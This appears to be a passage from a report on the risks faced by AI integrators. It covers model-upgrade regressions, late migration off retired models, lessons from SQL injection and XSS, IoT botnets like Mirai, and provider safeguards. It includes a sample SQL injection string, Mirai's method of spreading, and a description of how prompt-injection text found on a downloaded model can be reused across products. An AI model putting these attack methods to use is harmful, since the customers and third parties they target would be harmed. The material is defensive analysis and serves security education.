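Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much can change in a model upgrade. They ran 900 questions and tasks 50 times on each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They changed only the model's name in the request, as a developer in a hurry would. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

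| Upgrade and test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

An upgrade that raises the average can therefore still make a model worse at the one task a product depends on. When the researchers randomly shuffled the answers between versions, the same method found no reliable changes, so the changes in the table are not noise. But they chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so there would presumably be fewer changes in either direction for a product with easier tasks.

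The last drop also shows that the same change can be serious for one product and harmless for another. It shrank to just 0.04 points when the scoring allowed small differences in format. A customer reading an answer would not notice such differences, but if the pharmacy's booking software expects a date in one format and the new model writes it in another, the booking fails.

Rerunning the old tests once is not enough to catch this. If the success rate on a question falls from 95% to 75%, a single new attempt still has a 75% chance of succeeding. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the real changes. Twenty attempts at each important question would show a drop from 95% to 75% fairly clearly.

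Upgrading to a new model can take a lot of work. Pan and colleagues describe a team that keeps older models running beside newer ones because an upgrade can break its agent's workflow. At Tursio, the company in *Prompt Migration* (2025), moving the prompts to a new model took a couple of months the first time. A fixed procedure, with tests after each change, later shortened this to a couple of weeks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that forced replacements come about every 12 months, so teams may have to repeat this work every year.

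Many developers don't replace a retired model until after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and estimates that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Not all of these products had broken, because some were no longer in use and some developers were only tidying up. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of the late changes were repairs to products still in use, which suggests that roughly a third of all the changes were emergency repairs. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months.

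Some products failed without anyone noticing. Developers often write code that catches errors so users don't see a technical message. In 14 of the 180 genuine moves the reviewers checked, such code had hidden the failure, for instance by returning an empty result or an apology. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. At a pharmacy, similar code could report that it had found no dangerous drug combinations when it had not reached the model.

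Longer notice may help developers move in time. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 14% of the moves away from it were late. For most Anthropic models, which had about two months' notice, 79% to 97% of the moves were late. But for OpenAI models with about six months' notice, 59% to 97% were late, so the length of notice can't be the whole explanation. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which Kim suggests may have made developers plan ahead.

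Experience made little difference. Among 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements, 73% of the changes were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. These developers almost certainly knew that providers retire models, so they were probably late because nobody had the job of watching for the date. The study covers only public code whose developers named the old model when they made the change, and it misses abandoned products.

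Few of the developers seem to have tested the replacement thoroughly. Only 4.5% of their change descriptions mention a set of tests, and 11% of the changes add a line of code that checks a result. Other developers may have tested without recording it.

Kim proposes an automatic check that compares the model names in a product's code with the providers' retirement dates and blocks new releases as a date approaches. The check would have prevented most of the late changes in his data, and a developer could set it up without knowing anything about machine learning. The developer would also need the pharmacist's questions and correct answers, saved from the last time, to find out whether the new model still gives the right advice about ibuprofen.

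## How insecure early web applications were made safer

Many web developers of the late 1990s were in much the same position as today's integrators. They were often self-taught, their tools were new, and a page that worked in a demonstration could expose the whole customer database to a stranger. Two of the worst flaws of that time, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, now have reliable fixes. Their history shows which remedies help developers who aren't experts, although prompt injection may not have a similar fix.

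### How the two flaws work

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose the pharmacy's website lets a customer look up a booking by typing its code. The simplest program pastes the code between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE code = 'K7QX'
```

If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the database receives a different command:

```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'
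```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the code early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. One always equals one, so every row meets the condition and the visitor gets everybody's bookings. This attack is called *SQL injection*. On a page that searches by surname, the same mistake would cause an error for an honest customer called O'Brien.

A *parameterised query* sends the command and the visitor's text separately:

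```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE code = ?
```

The database interprets the command before it replaces the question mark with the visitor's input. It then looks for a booking whose code is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. Nothing the visitor types can change the command, so the developer doesn't have to recognise an attack.

*Cross-site scripting* (XSS) is a similar mistake in a web page. A browser runs any text between `<script>` tags as a program. If the pharmacy displays customers' reviews as they typed them, a review containing such a program will run in the browser of everyone who reads it, and can do whatever that reader could do on the site. Developers prevent this by *escaping* the text, which means replacing special characters with codes. A browser shows `&lt;` as `<` but does not treat it as the start of a tag. Developers who escaped each piece of text by hand missed some,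 so many modern page templates escape text automatically unless the developer switches this off.

### PHP and copied code

PHP, a language released in 1995, let people add small programs to a web page, and many beginners started with it. Its early versions made unsafe code the easiest kind to write. PHP did not automatically escape a visitor's text when printing it. Its original functions for MySQL, a popular database, did not support parameterised queries; a newer set added them in 2004. Until 2002, PHP turned every value in a web address into a program variable by default. In a carelessly written program, a visitor could become an administrator by adding `admin=1` to the address.

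PHP did have one protective default, "magic quotes", which put a backslash before quotation marks in incoming text. This would have stopped the attack on the booking page. But it didn't protect queries that contained a number without quotation marks, did little against XSS, and left stray backslashes in ordinary text. PHP removed it in 2012. US government guidance, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*, calls this kind of input cleaning brittle and recommends parameterised queries instead.

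Tutorials spread the unsafe pattern because pasting a form field into a query makes a short example that works the first time. Developers were still copying insecure code long after early PHP. In *Stack overflow considered harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security code copied from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Of the apps that contained such code, 97.9% had at least one insecure snippet.

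It is less clear how much PHP itself contributed to the problem. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) summarises two earlier studies with conflicting results. One found more flaws in applications written in PHP or by freelancers. The other compared applications that nine professional teams had built in Java, Perl or PHP, and found no link between language and security. Nine teams are too few to rule out a link, and the first result may reflect which developers chose PHP rather than the language itself. The nine-team study also found that automatic protections generally worked, but that developers neglected those they had to apply themselves.

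### Experiments on why developers err

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment first published in 2016. The researchers gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four short tasks, such as storing a user's login on the phone. Each task had a secure solution and an insecure one that also worked. The researchers restricted some participants to the official Android documentation, some to Stack Overflow and some to two books, and let the rest use anything.

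| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

Participants with Stack Overflow completed 67% of their tasks, compared with 40% for those with the official documentation. But both groups wrote 18 secure solutions, so the higher completion rate came entirely from 14 more insecure ones. That is worse than leaving those tasks unfinished, because code that doesn't work stays unpublished, while insecure code that works reaches customers. Participants with books produced nearly as much working code as those with Stack Overflow and the most secure solutions, so developers don't necessarily have to choose between working code and secure code. Participants who could choose their sources read plenty of official documentation but often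 pasted code from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

The 14 professionals finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their code was no more secure. The group was small, but the password study also found that knowing about security was not enough.

Naiakshina and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration page of a social network. The researchers told half the students to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about programming tools. Secure storage requires *hashing*, which converts each password into a code that is hard to reverse, so a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords. Half of each group used a framework (a ready-made base for building websites) with a function that hashes passwords properly. The table shows how many students reached industry best practice.

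| Instructions | With the built-in function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to store passwords securely | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Not told | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The ten students who hadn't been told to store the passwords securely all either stored them unprotected or didn't get their page to store anything. Five of them had the built-in function, and all five could explain hashing well afterwards. One of the five had rated their own security expertise at 23 out of 28, the joint highest score. The student with the lowest score, 8, reached best practice by using the built-in function, although he couldn't explain hashing correctly and his page didn't work. When the study was later extended to 40 students, only 2 of the 20 who hadn't been told to store passwords securely attempted it, compared with 14 of the 20 who had.

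The participants were students in a laboratory with no real passwords to protect, and several said they would have done better in a company. Some expected a supervisor or security expert there to ask for security or check for it. The pharmacy has only one web developer, so nobody there fills either role.

Another experiment tested the interface design of libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues asked 256 Python programmers to encrypt data and manage keys with one of five libraries. They told the programmers that the app's users might be in danger if someone read the users' data. The odds that working code was secure were about 11, 19 and 25 times as high with three libraries designed to be easy to use as with PyCrypto, the most popular library.

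Keyczar, the library with the factor of 25, was also the hardest to get working, largely because its documentation was poor. Participants produced only 23 working solutions with it, 18 of them secure. A developer who gives up on a library like that may switch to an unsafe one. PyCrypto was easier to get working, but eleven participants chose an outdated encryption method that its documentation advised against, and nine of them named blog or Stack Overflow posts with insecure examples as their source.

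Across all five libraries, programmers believed their code was secure when it was not in 78 of 396 tasks (19.7%). Experience with Python made no noticeable difference. Programmers with a background in security had about 1.6 times the odds of writing secure code, but this difference could be due to chance.

Evidence from published software also suggests that insecure defaults lead to mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) scanned 11,748 apps that used encryption and found at least one of six mistakes in 10,327 of them (88%). The most common was using a method that encrypts identical pieces of data identically, so an observer can see which pieces repeat. In 5,656 apps, the developer had named only a type of encryption, and the encryption software applied this weak method by default. The documentation didn't mention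 the default.

A better default would have prevented that mistake in almost half of the apps. But at most 3,033 of them had no other type of mistake, so the share of apps with any mistake would have fallen from 88% to no lower than 62%. Some of the mistakes may also have been harmless. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) point out in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that earlier scans of this kind did not check whether their findings were valid and serious.

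The studies measured different things, so the causes can't be ranked exactly from their results. But explicitly asking developers for security and giving them a better interface both had large effects, while greater knowledge had a small or uncertain effect. Teaching the pharmacy's developer about failures may therefore achieve less than expected if her manager never asks for security and her tools don't provide it.

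### Training, lists, scans and safer libraries

Training relies on developers being careful every time. Suppose a large website handles visitors' text in 400 places, and a well-trained developer gets each one right 99.5% of the time (both numbers are invented). The chance that all 400 are safe is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%, and an attacker needs only one mistake. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, says in an interview with OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, that the root cause of such mistakes is interfaces that make developers responsible for assembling commands safely. *Safe Coding* (2025), an article from Google, traces common memory errors to the same cause.

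Lists of common flaws help people decide what to learn and test, but they don't remove the flaws. The nonprofit MITRE publishes one of the best-known lists, and SQL injection and XSS are among the weaknesses that have been on it since 2009, according to a mailing-list post by Joe (2025). These flaws might have been even more common without the list, so their persistence is only weak evidence against its usefulness.

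Automatic scans can find mistakes that people overlook, though not all of them. Egele and colleagues' scanner ran out of time or memory on about 3,400 apps, more than a fifth of those it tried. Wang, Bangert and Kern report in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* that decades of inspection and testing have not reliably removed XSS from complex applications. Someone also has to repair what a scan finds, and many of the iPhone app developers didn't act on a warning.

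The fourth remedy is a library that makes the mistake hard to write. Google's own database functions accept commands only as a special type of value, which a developer can build from text in the program's source code but not from text that a visitor typed. If the developer tries anyway, the program will not *compile*, meaning that the code cannot be turned into runnable software. Google's page templates work similarly, with automatic escaping. Google says exceptions are very rare and need an expert's review.

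Around 2014, a single large Google application such as Gmail typically had tens of XSS flaws a year. Google's *Secure by Design* reports that the number of XSS flaws across the company has since fallen by more than a factor of ten, even though Google runs many more applications. Hundreds of applications built on its safest frameworks together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. The security team maintains the protections centrally, so application developers don't need to know the protections exist.

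These are Google's figures for its own method, and they come partly from a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Google raised the payments over the period, though, which should have increased the number of reports. The bigger problem is that the method is hard to copy elsewhere. Google controls its code and can make thousands of developers use the same libraries, but the pharmacy's developer can choose any library she finds and ignore its warnings.

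### How long the improvement took

SQL injection became known in the 1990s. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attacks peaked around 2010 and the flaw is now rare in websites. He credits better defaults and approaches after a decade of break-ins and leaks, but gives no figures. If his date is right, attacks peaked about six years after PHP gained parameterised queries for MySQL. That would fit the password experiment, in which students didn't use a safe function that was available to them.

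Other evidence looks less encouraging. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks XSS first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE compiled the list from 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Both accounts can be right, because the ranking reflects flaws reported in software products, not the share of websites that have them. A flaw can become rare on well-maintained sites and still turn up often in old or obscure products.

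SQL injection can still do enormous damage. In 2023 a criminal group used it to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer product for companies. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). MOVEit came from an established software company, and the remedy had been well known for about two decades, as the *Secure by Design Alert* from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted the following year. The alert blamed developers' "inattention to security best practices", as quoted in ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it's time to delete SQL injection flaws*. The experiments suggest that such inattention is normal, which is a good reason to choose tools that keep applications safe even when developers are not thinking about security.

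### Why prompt injection may not have the same cure

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure. A database can process a command and a value in different ways, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text it receives. The markers and training described earlier make an attack less likely to work but don't change this. He therefore considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection and expect somebody to invent an equivalent of the parameterised query, though he says many experienced web security specialists make the comparison.

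SQL didn't separate commands from data either, a point quoted in ITPro. Both arrive as one piece of text unless the developer uses parameters. Programmers added that separation later, and perhaps they can do the same for models, but parameters work because a database has exact rules for what counts as a command and never applies them to a parameter. A model has to interpret a customer's message in order to answer it, and attackers exploit that interpretation.

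Models have become considerably harder to fool since David C wrote, but an attacker who fails can still reword the message and try again. No number of attempts will change the command in a correct parameterised query.

Software around the model can restore some of the separation. David C points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, in which one model turns the user's request into a plan without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools, so it can supply a value for the plan, such as a date, but cannot add a step. A hostile email could still supply a false date. The design also suits only tasks whose steps are clear in advance, so it would work for "summarise today's bookings" but not for "do whatever this email asks".

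David C recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a *confused deputy* is a program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot fix a model and should instead limit what it can do. He endorses a rule from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, while the pharmacy's assistant reads a customer's booking note, it could do only what that customer could do. He also advises logging failed tool requests, since attackers usually need several attempts, and distrusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

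### Which lessons carry over to integrators

Safer libraries can help wherever ordinary software can enforce a rule. A toolkit for building assistants could require every function that reads bookings to receive a "logged-in customer" value, which only the login code can create. The model could request a booking but could not supply this value. A developer who let the model supply a customer number instead would get an error before launch. This would have prevented the leaky lookup tool described earlier, even if its developer had never heard of prompt injection. As with Google's database functions, the toolkit would need to make exceptions difficult, or developers might switch the rule off when it got in their way.

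The password experiment suggests an even easier measure for managers, which is to state safety requirements when they request software. A request for a new assistant could include the sentence "No customer may see another customer's booking," which gives the developer a reason to use what she already knows. But this only works for dangers that somebody thinks of.

Sample code matters, as early tutorials did, because developers copy what works, especially when they are short of time. Acar and colleagues' results suggest that telling developers to read the official documentation won't change this if the documentation is slower to use. A provider's shortest example should therefore include the login check, even if that makes the example ten lines longer and less attractive in a presentation.

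Wrong advice is much harder to prevent in this way. A library can block an answer about doses until a check has approved it, but it can't determine the right dose. Access rules have a milder version of the same problem, because a toolkit can require a developer to specify who may read a booking but can't verify that she has chosen correctly. Missing authorisation, the failure to check whether someone is allowed to do what they request, rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's 2025 list.

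## What connected devices show about security left to manufacturers

The *Internet of Things* (IoT) is the usual name for routers, doorbells, televisions and other everyday devices that connect to the internet. For years governments left the security of these devices to their manufacturers, with poor results. A web developer who learns of a flaw can repair it on her own server, so every later visitor gets the safe version, but the maker of a cheap internet camera may have no way to update the cameras it has already sold.

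### Security debt

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for a shortcut that somebody will have to fix later. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) explains it as a loan in which the principal is the gap between the actual decision and the ideal one, and the interest is the extra effort it takes to close that gap later. *Security debt* is technical debt that weakens a product's security. Teams may take it on knowingly or by accident, and according to *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019), it can build up into a significant risk if it goes unnoticed.

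Device makers took on a lot of this debt. They compete on price and earn little on each unit, and many made cameras or kettles long before they had to think about software. They often buy a chip and much of its software from one of a few suppliers, so products from many brands can share the same weakness. Giving every device the same factory password saves the work of generating and printing a different one for each. Leaving out an update system saves more, because the maker would otherwise have to pay programmers for years after the last sale.

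The comparison with a loan fails in two ways. If a device cannot receive updates, its maker cannot fix security flaws later without replacing the device. And borrowers normally pay their own interest, whereas most of the harm from insecure cameras fell on third parties.

### How Mirai spread

In August 2016 a program called Mirai began taking over connected devices and joining them into a *botnet*, a group of machines that an attacker controls. Its operators used the botnet for *denial-of-service attacks*, which send a target so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reconstructs Mirai's history from several sources, including traffic to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses, decoy devices and the victims' own records.

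A device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and insecure service. When it found one, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62, most of them factory settings. If a login worked, the infected device reported it to the attacker's server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai on the new device. The newly infected device then began the same search.

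A device whose factory login was on the list had about a one-in-six chance of being compromised in each attack, and about a 97% chance of being compromised within 20 attacks.

| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 (peak) | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | About 100,000 |

Factory passwords explain the first few hundred thousand infections, but not the peak. In late November a new version of Mirai also infected home routers through a flaw in their remote management, which better passwords would not have stopped. Deutsche Telekom's routers had this flaw but could receive automatic updates. Antonakakis and colleagues think the company's quick repair best explains why the number of infections then fell.

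The researchers traced six of the 46 different passwords in Mirai's published code to cameras from HiSilicon, a chip supplier, which shows how much the makers had in common. But among the infected devices that could be identified, the most common makers included Huawei, ZTE and Cisco, which were neither small nor new to software. Inexperience therefore can't be the whole explanation, even if it was common among the smaller firms.

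### Who bore the damage

One of Mirai's first targets was the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime. Mirai sent it 623 gigabits of traffic a second, 35 times the average for attacks on the site. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attacker was probably after gaming services that used Dyn rather than these companies. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, with 616 attacks.

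The cameras' owners had little reason to notice the attacks. If 200,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each had to send only about 3 megabits a second, roughly as much as a video call. Owners and victims were often on different continents. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the victims were in the United States.

Suppose a maker earns £1 on each of a million cameras, and giving each camera its own password would cost 10p (the numbers are invented). The maker would have to give up a tenth of its profit or raise the price. If it raised the price, buyers would probably choose a cheaper rival, because they can't see the difference in the shop and the rival films their front door equally well. If cameras without separate passwords later did £5 million of damage to strangers, spending £100,000 on passwords would have been a bargain for society,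 but neither the maker nor the buyers would have gained from it.

Martin Hurley of the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is more hopeful about buyers. In IASME's *One Year On*, he says that products are now so similar that consumers have more choice, and he doubts they would pick a less secure one. That may be true when they can tell which one is less secure. But *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), notes that consumers assume their devices are secure, and a buyer who assumes this about every camera has no reason to compare their security.

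### From guidance to law

Governments began with advice and moved to legal requirements over several years.

| In force from | Measure | Main content | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | UK Code of Practice | 13 guidelines for makers and sellers | No |
| February 2019 | European technical specification, which became the standard EN 303 645 in June 2020 | 13 baseline requirements that mirror the UK code | No |
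| January 2020 | California's SB-327 | "Reasonable" security features | Yes |
| 29 April 2024 | UK product security regime | Three of the code's guidelines | Yes |
| 11 September 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act, first part | Reporting of attacks and serious incidents | Yes |
| 11 December 2027 | EU Cyber Resilience Act, remainder | Secure defaults, updates and other duties | Yes |

California's law leaves "reasonable" mostly undefined. For a device that people can log in to from outside the home network, the law accepts either a password unique to that device or a requirement that the owner set a new password before first use. Only public authorities can enforce it, so the victim of a botnet can't sue a camera maker under this law.

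The UK regime is more specific. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessed default passwords, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period they will supply security updates for. According to a study for the UK government, respondents to a 2019 consultation considered the code's top three guidelines an appropriate minimum. The rules do not say how long the update period has to be, so a manufacturer can comply by publishing a very short one. DSIT puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day that a breach continues.

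The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It will require new products to have secure default settings and makers to fix flaws free of charge, through automatic updates where applicable. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) gives the general minimum support period as five years, but finds the wording vague enough to suggest that a shorter period is sometimes possible. The Act covers software as well as hardware, so it may apply to an integrator that sells a phone app.

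Many old devices are still in use, so it matters when the rules take effect. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the remaining obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products on the market by then are generally exempt from the remaining obligations unless someone substantially modifies them later. Their makers must still report attacks they learn of, even after support has ended, but they don't have to repair the flaw. A camera from 2026 could therefore legally remain insecure for as long as it works.

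### What the rules have changed so far

The DSIT study surveyed 33 manufacturers shortly before the UK regime took effect and looked for public evidence of compliance by 70.

| Requirement | Survey: all products comply | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No default passwords | 17 of 33 (52%) | 32 of 70 (46%), including partial compliance |
| Contact for reporting flaws | 19 of 33 (58%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |
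| Published update period | 9 of 33 (27%) | No clear information for 34 of 70 |

Thirty of the 33 manufacturers had heard of the UK's regulations, and those consulted generally found the requirements easy to implement, except for the update period. Yet only about half had stopped using default passwords, six years after the government first advised it. As with many integrators, knowing about a problem had not been enough to make them deal with it. A legal deadline may have been enough, since at least 85% expected to meet each requirement in time.

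The true level of compliance was probably lower. The researchers approached 394 manufacturers, and some declined to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. The survey also ended as the law came into force, so it provides a baseline but cannot measure the law's effect.

Manufacturers who wanted to comply with the new laws got little help from their suppliers. *RTFM* (Baldrian and Hallett, 2024) reviewed the documentation for nine chip platforms on which other companies build devices. Seven platforms supported *secure boot*, which checks that a device's software comes from its maker before running it. None of the documentation explained how to give each device its own password or included sample code for it, although this is the laws' best-known requirement. Some of the sample code for other features contained fixed passwords or keys, or used insecure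 defaults. The review did not cover community forums, where developers may find better or worse examples.

There is little public sign of enforcement. OPSS, which enforces the UK regime, groups its published actions from April 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for the security of connected devices. It may have settled cases privately or listed some under product safety. Checking compliance across so many products is also hard. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) describes this problem as unsolved for an earlier set of EU rules on wireless devices.

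In the EU, even awareness of the law is low. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security software, but the survey came from the Linux Foundation's research group and OpenSSF.

Meanwhile, botnets have grown. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) describes a botnet of more than 500,000 connected devices and Android systems that produced about a third of the attack traffic on one international network. The largest attack on that network reached 6.1 terabits a second, almost ten times the size of the attack on Krebs. Police acted against Aisuru and another botnet, Kimwolf, in late March 2026, but a company that sells protection against such attacks reported no improvement in Russia (CNews, *Ликвидация ботнетов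 Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками*, 2026). Cloudflare, a much larger company in the same business, counted more than 930 attacks of about a terabit a second or more in half a year, according to *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* (Antipov, 2026).

Attackers still use Mirai's code. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet that makes devices relay other people's traffic, which hides where it comes from. The botnet tries to guess passwords and exploits known flaws. Fortinet's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) lists ten of these flaws, the oldest from 2007. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that routers and cameras remain the main targets, and that a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment is still used in attacks.

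This evidence doesn't prove that the laws have failed, because botnets draw on devices from all over the world, many of them older than any of the rules, and faster home connections make each device more useful to an attacker. A fair test would compare new devices sold in the UK before and after April 2024. But the old flaws suggest that a ban on default passwords now addresses only part of the problem, as Antonakakis and colleagues expected in 2017.

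One recent case does not fit the usual account of careless manufacturers. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google and other investigators blamed the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong for putting malware into more than 1.3 million TV boxes before they were sold. Google says the company sold criminals access to the boxes. Better documentation would not help when a manufacturer profits from making its devices insecure.

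### How far the comparison with AI products holds

The two industries have a similar structure but differ in who can repair a product after it has been sold.

| Question | Connected devices | AI products on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the product? | Many firms, some very small | Many firms, some very small |
| Who supplies the central part? | A few chip makers | A few model providers |
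| Who bears the cost of a failure? | Often strangers | Often the product's own users, sometimes the integrator |
| Who can improve that part after the sale? | The device maker, if the device accepts updates | The provider, for all integrators at once |
| Who can switch it off? | Often only the owner | The provider |

The incentives are somewhat better for AI products than for connected devices. A customer who gets bad advice from a pharmacy's AI assistant can complain to the pharmacy, while a company under attack from 200,000 cameras does not know who made them. An integrator that exposes its API key also has to pay for the resulting abuse. But the pharmacy loses nothing if a customer never learns that the assistant's advice made him ill.

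The largest difference is the provider's control over a hosted model. If attackers find a text that fools the model, the provider can train against it or filter it out for everyone, including integrators who never heard of the attack. The provider can also suspend an integrator's account, which stops the assistant immediately. Google's action against Videostrong was slower and less complete. Google cut ties with the company and took legal action against the servers that controlled the botnet, but people still had the boxes in their homes.

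Retiring old models causes integrators a lot of trouble, but it also limits security debt. An assistant that everyone has forgotten stops working when the provider retires its model, so it cannot keep running 13-year-old software as a forgotten camera can. However, the provider does not control the parts the integrator supplies, such as the permissions and the leaflets.

Rules for devices are also easier to write. An inspector can buy two cameras and see whether they have the same password. "The assistant must not give dangerous advice" is much harder to check, because no single test can show whether an assistant complies. But rules as simple as the password one can cover some integration errors. An app must not contain the provider's secret key, and a server must not return one customer's records to another. Inspectors could test both without knowing any machine learning.

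### Models on the integrator's own machines

Some integrators download a model and run it on their own computers, perhaps to keep customers' data on site. The provider then can't update the model, watch for attacks or switch it off, so the product is much more like a connected camera. The model keeps the safeguards it was downloaded with until someone replaces it, and the software around it may not require a login by default, like many of the installations that Intruder found.

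The danger is greater when many products share the same weakness. Mirai needed only 62 logins because hundreds of thousands of devices shared them. Similarly, an attacker can download a popular model, search in private for text that fools it, and then try that text on every product that uses the model. This is less reliable than using a factory password because the products have different system prompts and permissions, but no provider can block the text for all of them.

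The Cyber Resilience Act's approach to updates would suit these products better than a password rule. A pharmacy that installs a model on its own server could decide before launch how long it will support the assistant, who will replace the model during that time, and who will switch the assistant off at the end. If it can't name anyone to do this work, a hosted model is probably safer.

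## What model providers supply to integrators and how they police them

A provider that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs and cut off an integrator that misuses it. But most of the help the provider gives integrators is published advice, tools and notices, which work only if somebody like the pharmacy's developer finds them and acts on them.

### What the developer gets

| What providers offer | On by default? | What she must do | Main cost to her | Evidence that it helps |
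|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guides | No | Read them and change her code | Time | Experiments with programmers suggest that advice alone achieves little |
| Example system prompts | No | Write her own, perhaps starting from the one Anthropic publishes for its app | Extra text to pay for in every request | A written policy cut one model's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% |
| Content filters | Partly: Google's API has a child-safety filter, but OpenAI's moderation service needs a separate request | Call the service and decide what happens to flagged text | Delay and wrongly blocked questions | Outside tests still got many harmful answers through APIs |
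| Injection filters | Not reliably, since Anthropic describes its own as part of its products | Build or buy one | Extra checks on everything the assistant reads | Anthropic's filters cut successful attacks in one coding test from 9.26% to 2.05% |
| Evaluation tools | No | Supply questions and correct answers | A pharmacist's time | The results are only as good as the questions |
| Notice of model changes | Yes | Watch for the date and test the replacement | Retesting | In Kim's study of public code, 82% of moves came after the shutdown |

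The same model can come with different defaults depending on who hosts it. As of 2025, Microsoft's cloud filtered traffic to the OpenAI models it hosted, and customers needed Microsoft's permission to turn the filters off completely. Meta released its filter, Llama Guard, as a separate model, so it has no effect until a developer downloads it, runs it and decides what to do with its results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Four groups of these questions matter most to integrators.

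| Company | Protective measures for users and integrators | Usage policy | Releases and versions | How people use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| Google | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| OpenAI | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Meta | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
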